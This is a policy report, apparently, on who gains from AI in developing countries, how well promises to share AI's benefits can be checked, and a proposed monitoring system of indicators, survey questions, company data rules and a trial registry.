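| Owners of AI companies | Profits and tax of all companies together | The part that comes from AI |
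| Exporters of chips, electronics and minerals | Exports by product | Imported parts, and whether the product went into AI |
| Builders and owners of data centres | Foreign investment | Jobs that last, and profits that later leave |
| Families of workers abroad | Money received from abroad | How far AI affects the jobs that pay for it |
| Consumers | Prices of goods and services | Free services and many improvements in quality |

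Profits are the hardest to trace. When a Kenyan firm pays for a chatbot subscription, Kenya records an import, and the profit appears wherever the AI company books it. Large multinationals report their profits and tax by country to tax authorities, but governments publish only totals that cover many companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much profit an AI company makes from users in Kenya or how much tax it pays there. Local firms usually have only a small share of the business. The World Bank examined about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that most adapt existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1 per cent work on advancing AI itself. Start-ups that build on a foreign company's model pay that company part of what they earn from each sale.

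Governments have much better data on exports. According to the World Bank, goods that AI depends on, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, rose from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these goods by value. The five largest exporters among those countries were China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is low-income.

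Export values overstate what a country earns. If a Malaysian factory imports parts for $80 and sells the finished equipment for $100, Malaysia earns at most $20, and less if foreign owners take the profit. A country that mines copper keeps more of the export price, but its customs records do not show whether the copper was used in a data centre or a car.

In 2025 data centres accounted for more than a fifth of foreign investment in projects built from scratch, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten countries that received the most data-centre investment. Economists disagree about how many lasting jobs data centres create. Data centres also use a great deal of electricity, and the International Energy Agency estimates that demand from AI data centres rose by 17 per cent in 2025. Where supply cannot keep up, households that never use AI pay more for power.

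AI may also shift income from workers to owners. In European regions, each doubling of AI innovation was associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 per cent in workers' share of income. The World Bank gives no similar estimate for developing countries, where so many people work for themselves that wages and profits are hard to separate.

Some countries could lose income if AI affects their citizens' jobs abroad. Tajikistan's direct exposure to AI is low, but money sent home by workers abroad equalled 48 per cent of its GDP in 2024, and most of it came from Russia. When Murugan and colleagues included the exposure of the countries where the money is earned, Tajikistan's exposure score rose from 0.22 to 0.30, moving it from the bottom quarter of countries to around the top quarter. The true risk is probably smaller, because the calculation uses the average exposure of all Russian jobs. Many Tajik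 migrants work on building sites, which AI has affected much less than offices.

Consumers may gain the most, and nobody measures their gain by country. Someone who would have paid $3 a month for a free chatbot is $3 a month better off, but this adds nothing to GDP. If AI makes tutoring or legal advice cheaper, real incomes rise. The World Bank thinks this is probably happening in some services in developing countries, but says nobody has yet measured the full effect.

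### Why the estimates date quickly

Every term in the formula can change within a year or two, and because the terms multiply, modest changes add up. If exposure, adoption and savings all rose in the two invented countries, the results might be:

- Richer country: 40% × 60% × 40% = 9.6%, instead of 3%
- Poorer country: 15% × 30% × 40% = 1.8%, instead of 0.25%

The poorer country's gain is seven times its old value, and the richer country's is a little over three times. The ratio of the richer country's gain to the poorer country's falls from 12 to about 5, while the difference grows from 2.75 to 7.8 percentage points. A projection made with the old numbers would have been wrong about both the size of the gains and how unequal they were.

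Exposure scores reflect what AI could do when researchers created them, and most assume it can't do manual work. The World Bank estimates that about a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed by 2035 if AI progresses moderately, and more than half if it learns to do routine physical work. The savings in the formula are also out of date, because they come largely from trials of models released in 2022 and 2023.

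Even recent studies contain assumptions that no longer hold. In December 2025, Chaar and colleagues listed language among the barriers to adoption and gave Claude's poor results in Yoruba as an example, but the strongest generally available version of Claude has since almost closed that gap. The price of output from a model about as good as the first ChatGPT also fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024, according to the World Bank.

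Adoption is the most important term and the hardest to estimate. In the World Bank's main scenario, the share of people using ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. In a faster scenario, use rises in a straight line to 95 per cent in 2055 and reaches nearly 20 times its 2025 level by 2035, which implies that the 2025 level was below 2 per cent. A tenfold increase from that level would bring use to under 20 per cent in 2035, yet Microsoft estimates that 16.2 per cent of working-age people in the Global South already used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

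The two figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft counts every major chatbot and may overstate use in poor countries, whereas the World Bank started from visits to ChatGPT on mobile phones. But by one measure, use in 2026 has nearly reached the level forecast for 2035, so the forecast won't help a finance minister much until someone establishes the starting point.

Estimates for the poorest countries may go out of date more slowly than those for rich ones, because more than half the people in low-income countries had no electricity in 2023, and better AI models will not change that.

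## Promises to share AI's benefits, and how earlier global promises were checked

AI companies, governments and the UN have promised to spread AI's benefits widely. To tell whether they have kept these promises, an outsider needs to know who owes what to whom, in which unit, by when, and who checks. Most of the promises so far include only some of these details.

### Three forms of sharing

The unit of measurement depends on what the promisor means by sharing. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The units in the table are the obvious choices and don't come from that paper.

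| What someone shares | Examples | Unit | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Hours of computing, people trained | AI developers in poorer countries |
| Access to finished systems | Cheaper apps, models that anyone can download | Users | People and firms already online |
| Money from AI | Cash transfers, company shares, a global fund | Dollars | Whoever the payer chooses, including people offline |

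Resources are of little use on their own, because a university with donated chips still needs engineers and electricity. Money is the most flexible, since recipients can spend it on a clinic or a road if they need that more than AI. Governments have so far shared little in any of these ways. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, for example, approved less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

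*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and providing training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The safety condition makes sense, but it makes promises harder to check. A company that withholds its best model from Kenya may be breaking a promise about access or keeping one about safety, and an outsider could tell which only if the company had to give its reasons.

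### What companies have promised

OpenAI made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its 2018 charter, and *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) still gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, but that legal form doesn't require it to give away profits. Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise like these, because humanity includes the company's own shareholders and customers as well as farmers in Malawi.

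OpenAI once had a more specific arrangement, in which investors could earn returns only up to a high cap and anything above it would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It replaced this with ordinary shareholdings in 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* values the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion and announces an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and one other area, but sets no deadline.

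The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). Anyone will be able to check this, because American charities file annual tax returns that list their grants. Fortune (2026) lists the purposes as health research and softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. But the Foundation could keep its pledge without spending any of the money in poor countries.

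The Windfall Clause, which researchers proposed in 2019, is more ambitious. A company would commit in advance to donating part of its profits once they passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Promising early is cheap, because no company is close to such profits. Suppose the clause took 20 per cent of annual profits above 1 per cent of world output, which is roughly $1.2 trillion:

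- A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe nothing.
- A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% × $300 billion = $60 billion.

$60 billion divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would be about $86 each. But AI could make many companies rich without any of them crossing the threshold, in which case every signatory would keep the promise without paying anything. No leading AI company has adopted such a clause.

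### What governments and the UN have promised

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the Global South. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing the summit's New Delhi Declaration. The signatories recognised the importance of affordable AI for all countries and "took note" of several voluntary initiatives, without naming a sum or a date. One of these initiatives is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which covers access to basic AI resources. The declaration calls the charter voluntary and non-binding, although *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes it as committing nations to expand affordable access. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 25 countries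 and organisations endorsed the charter.

Thirteen AI companies made more specific promises at the summit. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to improve their testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The Asia Group says the findings are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

The promise on usage data is easy for Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep, because they were already publishing such data when they signed it. The other companies have no common standard to follow for analysing usage while protecting privacy, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Without one, the thirteen companies could publish measures that can't be compared with one another.

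The promise on languages doesn't specify how many languages the companies will test or how well their models should perform. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise a massive step forward but want companies to publish detailed results and let outsiders run their own tests, so that it doesn't become a "box-checking exercise". The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, in which organisations voluntarily describe their own practices.

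Microsoft also said at the summit that it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This target has a sum and a date, but the money is an investment, so Microsoft will own much of what it builds and charge people to use it. It could also meet the total by building data centres in a few large middle-income countries, which would do little for Malawi or Burundi.

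UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, committing to connect the 2.6 billion people then offline to the internet by 2030 and agreeing to review progress in 2027. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which produces these estimates, put the number offline at 2.2 billion in 2025. Some of the 400 million difference arose because ITU revised its earlier estimates, not because more people got connected, so the review will need a recalculated starting point.

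The Compact also led to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported in July 2026 that adoption in the Global South was "lagging far behind" the North. The panel found that access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and this prevented blindness because a care network was already there to treat them. A government that promised only the software could keep its promise without preventing any blindness. The panel won't judge whether governments keep their promises, since its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

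The panel also suggests that a Global Fund on AI may help pay for computing power, data and energy. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, from an earlier advisory body, proposed a similar fund. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion, or about 44 cents for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

| Promise or proposal | Who owes | What, in which unit | To whom | By when | Who checks |
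|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' founding statements | Each company | Benefits, no unit | Everyone | No date | Nobody |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | The Foundation | $1 billion | Its chosen causes | March 2027 | Anyone, from tax returns |
| Windfall Clause (proposal) | Companies that sign | A share of very high profits | Undecided, possibly people worldwide | When profits pass the threshold | Undecided, possibly a trust |
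| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries and two organisations | Cooperation, no unit | All countries | No date | Nobody |
| Companies' usage data | 13 companies | Published findings, no minimum | Policymakers and researchers | Geneva summit, 2027 | The companies themselves |
| Companies' language tests | 13 companies | Better tests, no number | Speakers of under-represented languages | No date | The companies themselves |
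| Microsoft's investment | Microsoft | $50 billion | The Global South | 2030 | Nobody outside Microsoft |
| Global Digital Compact, internet access | UN members jointly | People connected | 2.6 billion people offline | 2030 | UN review, using ITU's estimates |
| Global Fund on AI (proposal) | No named donors | $3 billion | Developing countries | No date | Undecided |

The Compact's promise on internet access is the easiest to check, but it isn't about AI. UN members made that promise jointly, so if a billion people are still offline in 2030, no single government will have broken it.

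### The $100 billion climate pledge

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, find that earlier efforts to share the benefits of genetic resources and space technology had mixed results and rarely reduced power imbalances. Promises with numerical targets are more useful precedents for measurement, and the best known is about climate change.

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries committed to jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Unlike most of the AI promises, the pledge specified an amount, a group of recipients and a deadline. But governments had not agreed on what counted as climate finance. They also allowed both public and private money, so a private investment that a government had encouraged could count towards the total.

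The OECD, which kept the count for the donors, reported $83.3 billion for 2020 and $115.9 billion for 2022, so by its figures the donors met the target two years late. Oxfam, a charity, put the real value of the 2022 total at no more than $35 billion. In an earlier dispute, the OECD counted about $62 billion for 2014, and India's finance ministry replied that the only hard figure available was $2.2 billion.

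Neither side had to invent anything to reach such different totals. Suppose a donor lends a country $100 million on easy terms to rebuild a road with better flood drains:

- At face value, the loan counts as $100 million.
- If the repayments are worth $70 million in today's money, the gift inside the loan is $30 million.
- If flood protection is 40 per cent of the project, the climate part of that gift is $12 million.
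- If the donor took the money from its health aid budget, the country's total aid hasn't grown at all.

The OECD's totals count loans at face value, and most of the public money came as loans. Oxfam counted only the part of each loan that amounted to a grant, and it counted less of the money for projects in which climate was one aim among several. The Copenhagen text also called for "new and additional" money but didn't say what it should be additional to, so nobody could settle whether the money provided met that condition.

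The lesson for AI is that whoever makes a promise should agree with the recipients, when making it, on how to count its value. Suppose a company promises a poor country free subscriptions worth $240 million a year, and gives a million people a plan that costs $20 a month. The $240 million is correct at list price, but if those people would have paid only $3 a month, the gift is worth $36 million a year to them. The cost to the company is a third number. Without an agreed rule, the company will probably report the $240 million.

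### Vaccines through COVAX

In 2020 the World Health Organization and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly for many countries. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover the most vulnerable 20 per cent of people in each participating country first. A dose is easy to define, so COVAX avoided the main problem with climate finance.

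| | Around the deadline (January 2022) | When COVAX closed (end of 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses delivered by COVAX | 1 billion | Nearly 2 billion |
| Vaccination in poorer countries | About 1 in 10 people in low-income countries had one dose or more | 57% of people in 92 lower-income economies had two doses |
| Vaccination elsewhere | About 3 in 4 people in high-income countries had one dose or more | 67% of people worldwide had two doses |

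COVAX nearly reached its target, but two years late. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, stopped exporting vaccines for most of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

The number of doses delivered also differs from the number of people vaccinated. If a country receives 1,000 doses, 100 of them expire in storage, and each person needs two, the country can fully vaccinate 450 people. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because the doses were too close to expiring. Clinics also needed refrigerators, staff and patients who wanted the vaccine.

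Timing also mattered, and totals of doses or people vaccinated don't show it. If two countries each vaccinated a million people, one at the end of June 2021 and the other a year later, their totals would be the same by the end of 2022. But the first would have had 18 million person-months of protection and the second 6 million. Most people in the second country would also have gone through the worst waves of the epidemic unprotected.

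The vaccination rates also reflect doses that countries bought themselves or received directly from other governments, outside COVAX. COVAX supplied about three-quarters of the doses that went to low-income countries, but its share was often smaller in richer members of the group of 92.

The lesson is to count the people who benefit by the promised date, rather than the goods sent. A million AI licences for teachers are like vaccine doses that have reached an airport but not patients, and some teachers will never log in. Lateness may matter even more with AI, because models go out of date within a year or two. A tutoring system promised for 2027 but delivered in 2029 may be no better than what pupils can get free by then.

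### The argument over binding targets

Neither the climate pledge nor COVAX's target was legally enforceable. Promises about AI could be made binding, but fewer governments and companies might then make them. Giving away profits could conflict with company directors' duty to shareholders. Governments see AI as a strategic asset and may refuse to be legally bound to share it. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation rejected centralised oversight of AI, but the United States signed the non-binding declaration.

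The number of signatories is weak evidence for this objection. The Asia Group says the declaration's non-binding form made it easier for diverse countries to take part, and far more countries endorsed it than the 57 that Singh and colleagues say backed the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. But the Paris statement was also non-binding. Britain refused to sign it partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security, while the United States objected to excessive regulation. These governments were reacting to the statement's content, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a promise were binding.

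Markets might also spread AI without any promises. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices have fallen quickly. The main chatbots also have free plans. If this continues, negotiators could spend years on a target that companies would have met anyway. A fixed target can also go out of date. A promise made in 2023 to give every school a model as good as the first ChatGPT would cost very little to keep today, but it would not help the schools much.

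Klinova, who works on AI at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, replies that markets often fail to bring the newest technology to the poorest communities. Even an AI system that could discover drugs might not be used on diseases found mainly in poor countries, because drug companies have long neglected them. She adds that smartphones have reached villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation, so a product can spread widely without making people prosperous. The evidence on usage supports her on the poorest countries, since most people in low-income countries are still offline and Microsoft's ratio of AI use in the North to AI use in the South has not fallen since early 2025.

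The market argument is also weaker than it appears, even where it is right. A company that is confident its product will reach a certain number of poor users by 2030 risks very little by promising that number. The promise matters only if the market falls short, which is when poorer countries would need it.

The objection that binding targets discourage people from making promises is harder to answer, especially when the promises come from governments. No court can make a rich country send money abroad. But a promise can be precise without being binding. The $100 billion climate finance promise was not binding, but it had a sum and a date, so donors had to admit that they had missed it in 2020. Even a precise promise may not be kept, though. The UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income, is decades old and easy to check, but only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded it in 2023.

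The case for binding promises is stronger for companies, because courts in their own countries can enforce a contract. OpenAI's profit cap shows what can happen when a company is able to renegotiate a commitment. The cap would have cost investors the most if AI became enormously profitable, and OpenAI dropped it as that prospect came closer. The Foundation's $130 billion stake is substantial compensation, but nobody outside the negotiations could insist on the original terms. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep such promises if they are legally binding from the start. A contract that required payment only above a set level of profit would also partly answer the objection about shareholders, since anyone who bought shares after the company signed it would know the terms.

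## What a monitoring system would need

Most promises to share AI's benefits don't specify what to measure, and few name an outsider who will check. Checking them would require a few indicators that track people from getting a tool to living better because of it, and organisations that collect the data regularly. Adan and colleagues point out that AI governance has no systematic mechanism for spreading AI fairly, and nobody measures the spread systematically either. The UN, the World Bank, the OECD and ITU have each begun or proposed part of such a system. The proposals below are new unless attributed to an organisation. The new ones include the set of indicators as a whole, the data-sharing rules and the worked commitment.

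### Ten indicators

Each link between a tool and a better life needs one or two indicators:

| Link | Indicator and definition | Source | Frequency | Breakdown | Coverage now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Language accuracy: share of people whose main language the best free model handles at least 90% as accurately as English | Fixed panel of language tests | Each major model | Language, country | Company scores for very few African languages, scattered academic tests | A good score doesn't guarantee good advice |
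| Within reach | Connected adults: share who own a smartphone and went online in the past three months | Household surveys | Two years | Income, sex, place | National totals for most countries, breakdowns for fewer | Misses power cuts and shared phones |
| Within reach | Cost of connection: monthly data plus 1/36 of the price of a basic smartphone, as a share of the income of the poorest 40% | Price data | One year | Country, income | Data prices for most countries, phone prices for fewer | Spreads out a cost that buyers often pay at once |
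| Used | Knowing use: share of adults who knowingly used an AI tool in the past three months | Household surveys, with company counts in between | Two years (surveys), three months (counts) | Income, sex, place, language | Mainly rich and middle-income countries | Counts a single question |
| Used | People served: share of adults who received a service that relies on AI, such as a forecast | Household surveys, programme records | Two years | Income, sex, place | Single programmes | Recipients may not know that AI was involved |
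| Used well | Regular use: share of adults who use AI at least weekly for work, study, health or farming | Household surveys | Two years | Income, sex, place, language | Mainly rich countries | Frequent use can still do harm |
| Used well | Sound answers: share of a random sample of real answers that local experts judge correct and safe | Audits of each service | One year | Language, subject | A few tools | Costly, and experts disagree |
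| Gain | Measured gain: average improvement in income, health or learning compared with similar people without the tool | Randomised trials | One year (summary) | Income, sex | A small number of trials | Trials are short and test older models |
| Gain survives | Jobs at risk: employment in the occupations that AI could most easily replace | Labour force surveys | One year | Sex, age, place | Patchy in low-income countries | Jobs also disappear for other reasons |
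| Gain survives | Living standards: consumption of the poorest 40% in areas that got an AI service early and in areas still waiting | Household budget surveys | Three to five years | Income, place | Surveys exist, but without this comparison | Small effects are hard to detect |

The indicators for knowing use and regular use build on ITU's work on household surveys. Those for sound answers and measured gain build on the World Bank's steps for evaluating an AI tool, which are close to the Center for Global Development's four levels of evaluation. The World Bank adds that a model's accuracy can drift as conditions change, so testers have to keep checking the model against local data after launch.

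The cost of connection shows why most links need more than one figure. In a country at the top of the low-income group, average income is about $95 a month, and the poorest 40 per cent have roughly half that. A smartphone at 60 per cent of a month's average income costs $57, or $1.58 a month over three years, and 5 GB of data at 10 per cent of average income costs $9.50 a month. Together they take 23 per cent of a poor person's income. But the full price of the phone is more than a poor person's monthly income, so the 23 per cent figure has to appear beside the share of adults who own a smartphone.

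The measures of connected adults and connection cost are closest to ready. CADE reports that ITU's connectivity index already covers 159 economies with ten indicators, including affordability, though mostly as national averages. Statisticians can also estimate jobs at risk wherever a country runs a labour force survey. Measures of language accuracy, sound answers and company counts could be ready within a year because the tests, models and usage records already exist. Measuring regular use, knowing use and people served requires new interviews in low-income countries. Measuring gain and living standards also requires new data, and will take longest because a trial or a budget survey often takes more than a year.

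### A short set of questions for household surveys

Work on standard survey questions is further along than any other part of a monitoring system. From March to July 2025, statisticians from national offices and international organisations met in an ITU subgroup to work out how household surveys should ask about AI. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) recommends five topics: use, awareness, frequency, the area of life in which people use AI, and the activities they use it for. It advises countries to ask only about conscious use, since people can't report what they don't notice. It also advises against questions such as "Have you used AI?", because respondents may not know what counts as AI.

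The subgroup compared nine existing questionnaires, which cover such different periods that a standard is necessary. Austria asks whether people have ever used AI tools to generate content, Britain asks about the past month, Brazil and Eurostat about the past three months, and the UN Development Programme about the past twelve. Someone who tried ChatGPT once ten months ago would count as a user in the Austrian and UN surveys but not in the British, Brazilian or Eurostat ones. The seven national surveys in the comparison come from high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

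The subgroup could not decide whether to ask about activities, such as translating a text, or about areas of life, such as education. People recognise activities more easily, but a list of activities goes out of date quickly. Areas of life stay the same from one survey to the next, but respondents may not connect them with AI unless the interviewer gives examples. The subgroup wants countries to test the wording on respondents before it chooses.

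ITU's expert group accepted the recommendations in September 2025 and asked the subgroup to assess whether AI belongs in the core set of indicators that ITU asks countries to collect. The subgroup's second report, Paredes (2026), *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence*, went to the expert group's September 2026 meeting.

A version for poor countries could have six questions:

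1. In the past three months, have you used a tool that answers your questions or writes for you, such as [local examples]?
2. Has anyone used such a tool on your behalf, or have you called a phone line that answers with a computer voice?
3. How often?
4. Was it for work, study, health, farming or something else?
5. Did you do anything differently as a result, and did it leave you better or worse off?
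6. If you have not used one, what is the main reason?

The first, third and fourth questions follow ITU's priorities. The sixth covers a topic that the subgroup left for later, although Austria and Brazil already ask about it. The second and fifth are new. Answers to the fifth are opinions and can't replace a trial, but they would show where to run one. To find people served by predictive AI, interviewers should ask about the service without mentioning AI, with a question such as "Did you get a rain forecast by phone before planting?" A farmer can answer that, and the forecaster knows whether AI produced the forecast.

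The number of interviews determines how small a change these questions can detect. Afrobarometer averaged about 1,370 interviews per country in its 39-country round, of which about 550 would be with people in the poorest 40 per cent. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a sample drawn village by village may be only as informative as a random sample half its size. On that assumption, a rise in use among the poorest from 10 to 15 per cent between two rounds could be due to chance, because a change would have to be about 5.5 points to stand out. With 2,400 interviews per country, it would have to be about 4 points.

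### Company data under common rules

The usage findings that AI companies promised at the New Delhi summit are meant to provide evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations. Sharing through collaborations would make common definitions easier to apply, since one organisation could receive every company's figures in the same form.

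OpenAI's published data already rank countries and break messages down by age and sex. However, OpenAI knows age only for users who state it, and it estimates sex from first names, leaving out names that aren't typically masculine or feminine. The method can't distinguish rich users from poor ones. Company data should therefore cover countries and frequency of use, and surveys should cover income and sex.

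Comparable figures would require every company to follow the same rules:

- **Users:** Count accounts active in the past 28 days, and report messages separately, so that a few heavy users can't stand in for many light ones.
- **Levels:** Publish the number per 1,000 adults in each country, not only a rank.
- **Routes:** Give separate totals for personal accounts, institutional accounts and other firms' products built on the model.
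- **Free service:** State which model free users in each country get, and with what limits.
- **Location:** Describe how the company assigns users to countries and how it treats VPNs.
- **Revisions:** Recalculate earlier figures whenever the method changes.

Privacy thresholds need the most care, because a simple one hides much of the data on poor countries. Suppose a company samples 1 million accounts, sorts them by main task into 40 types, and publishes no figure based on fewer than 100 people. A rich country with 50,000 accounts in the sample averages 1,250 per task, so nearly all its figures are published. A poor country with 3,000 averages 75, so most of its figures are withheld. The company could merge the 40 tasks into 8 broader ones, which would raise the poor country's average to 375, or combine four quarterly samples. It could also sample more heavily in small countries. The threshold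 should count people rather than conversations, since a single programmer could produce 100 conversations in a week.

Adding up the companies' figures would count some people twice. If 10 per cent of adults use ChatGPT, 6 per cent use Gemini and half of the Gemini users also use ChatGPT, then 13 per cent of adults use at least one of them, not 16. Surveying people about which tools they use can measure the overlap.

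Companies already share other kinds of data with public bodies. The Development Data Partnership (2026) describes how Ookla, which measures internet speeds, supported work by the Inter-American Development Bank and ITU on connecting schools in Guatemala. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has provided data to the World Bank. But outsiders may be unable to repeat analysis that relies on such arrangements. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, omits some restricted data. An agreement to share AI usage data should therefore allow the public release of country totals from the start.

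Buying web-traffic estimates would not require the companies' consent, but the estimates cover poorer countries badly. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis of figures from the traffic-data firm SimilarWeb, left 11 countries out of its comparison of users' ages for lack of data. Most were small European countries, and one was Senegal. SimilarWeb is unlikely to have enough data for Burundi if it has too little for Estonia.

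### The same languages for every model

Companies choose which languages to report, and a company that tests Swahili but not Wolof will make its product look better than it is. A fixed panel of languages would remove that choice. It could consist of the 40 most spoken languages in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, plus 10 that an outside body draws at random from the smaller ones. For each language, native speakers would write the questions and mark the answers, and the test would include unscripted speech recorded over a phone.

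The testers should use the model that free users get, at its ordinary settings. They should keep the questions secret, because a company that trains on them will raise its score without improving its product. Replacing a third of the questions each year would limit leaks and leave enough old questions to compare one year with the next.

Averaging results across a country can also hide poor service for some of its people. Suppose half the people speak a language in which the model reaches 96 per cent of its English score, 30 per cent speak one in which it reaches 91 per cent, and 20 per cent speak one in which it reaches 70 per cent. The average is 89 per cent, which seems close to English. Reporting the share of people whose language passes a 90 per cent threshold, here 80 per cent, would reveal the fifth of the country whose service is much worse.

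A test of general knowledge may still leave out what people need. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, is surveying people who work in food systems to find problems that AI could help solve. It plans to turn the answers into tests, which it calls community-aligned benchmarks. A language panel could include tasks of this kind, such as judging from a farmer's description whether stored maize is safe to eat.

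### A registry that includes failures

Disappointing results are easier to leave unpublished. Suppose ten teams test similar AI tutors and find effects of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 standard deviations. The average is 0.04. If only the best four results are published, a minister reading them will expect an effect of 0.175, more than four times the average across all ten.

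Economists can already register trials in advance with the American Economic Association, but registering doesn't oblige them to publish the result. A registry for AI trials in poorer countries would need each team to enter its plan before the trial and its result within a year of the trial's end, whatever it is. The entry should give the model and version, what the comparison group received, results for poorer participants, and effects on people outside the trial. Funders could enforce this by holding back the last tenth of a grant until the team enters its result. The World Bank wants international institutions and donors to prioritize funding such evaluations, which would let them set this condition.

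Because models change during a trial, the World Bank suggests tracking a model's performance and its impact together. A registry could do this across trials. If AI tutors running on newer models had larger effects than those running on older models in similar schools, a government could better judge whether a two-year-old result still applied.

The registry should also record harm from tools that nobody tested properly. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised food grain because a government's AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found that flawed decisions had excluded thousands of people. Private suppliers may not have to disclose their code or data, so a public list of such cases may be the only warning other governments get.

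### Who would run it

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is the nearest thing to an independent judge. In the *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026), the Secretary-General calls it the first global, fully independent scientific body tasked with assessing AI's real impacts across economies and societies. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). But the panel can only assess evidence that someone has collected. *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* (Naliaka, 2026) reports the panel's preliminary finding that AI is developing faster than people can measure its impact.

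Rich countries already have official statistics on AI use that poorer ones lack. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026) covers both firms and citizens. OECD (2026) figures show that individuals' AI use differs by 53.6 percentage points between age groups, about 21 points each by education and income, and 4.2 points between men and women. Nobody can make this comparison for low-income countries. Even the United States has gaps in its data, and Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that partial answers to basic questions, such as how many workers use AI and for what, are not enough.

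A small statistical unit would be enough to fill the gap, and ITU or the UN's statistics division could host it. The unit would hold the survey questions, run the language panel, receive the companies' counts and keep the registry. It would also need the right to check a sample of those counts against the companies' records. The World Bank warns that voluntary standards alone won't make AI safe, because companies don't always have a reason to build in safeguards. They may also lack a reason to report accurate figures about themselves. To protect itself from pressure, the unit should announce publication dates a year ahead and take no more than a fifth of its budget from any one funder.

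The UN's next set of development goals could give the indicators a permanent place. The current goals run to 2030, and Melamed and Ladd argue in *People, Power, and AI* that governments will have to interpret any later goals in light of AI. The paper doesn't propose a list of AI indicators. If governments want one, they will need a baseline before 2030, so interviews would have to start in 2027 or 2028.

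### A promise worked through from start to finish

As things stand, nobody could check a promise by companies and governments that half of adults in low-income countries will benefit from AI by 2030.

Those who made the promise would first have to define the population as people aged 18 and over in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income in 2026. They would keep the same list of countries until 2030, so that reclassifying a country doesn't change the result.

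Defining a benefit is harder, because a survey can't show how each person would have fared without the service, and so can't count who gained. Trials measure averages, and an average gain of $10 could mean that everyone gained $10 or that half gained $30 and the other half lost $10. A workable rule is to count an adult as benefiting if she regularly uses or receives a service for which a trial found an average gain of at least $10 a year, after costs, among people like her. If a trial finds that stronger businesses gain and weaker ones lose, as in Kenya, only owners of stronger businesses count. For health and learning, those making the promise would agree in advance which improvements qualify.

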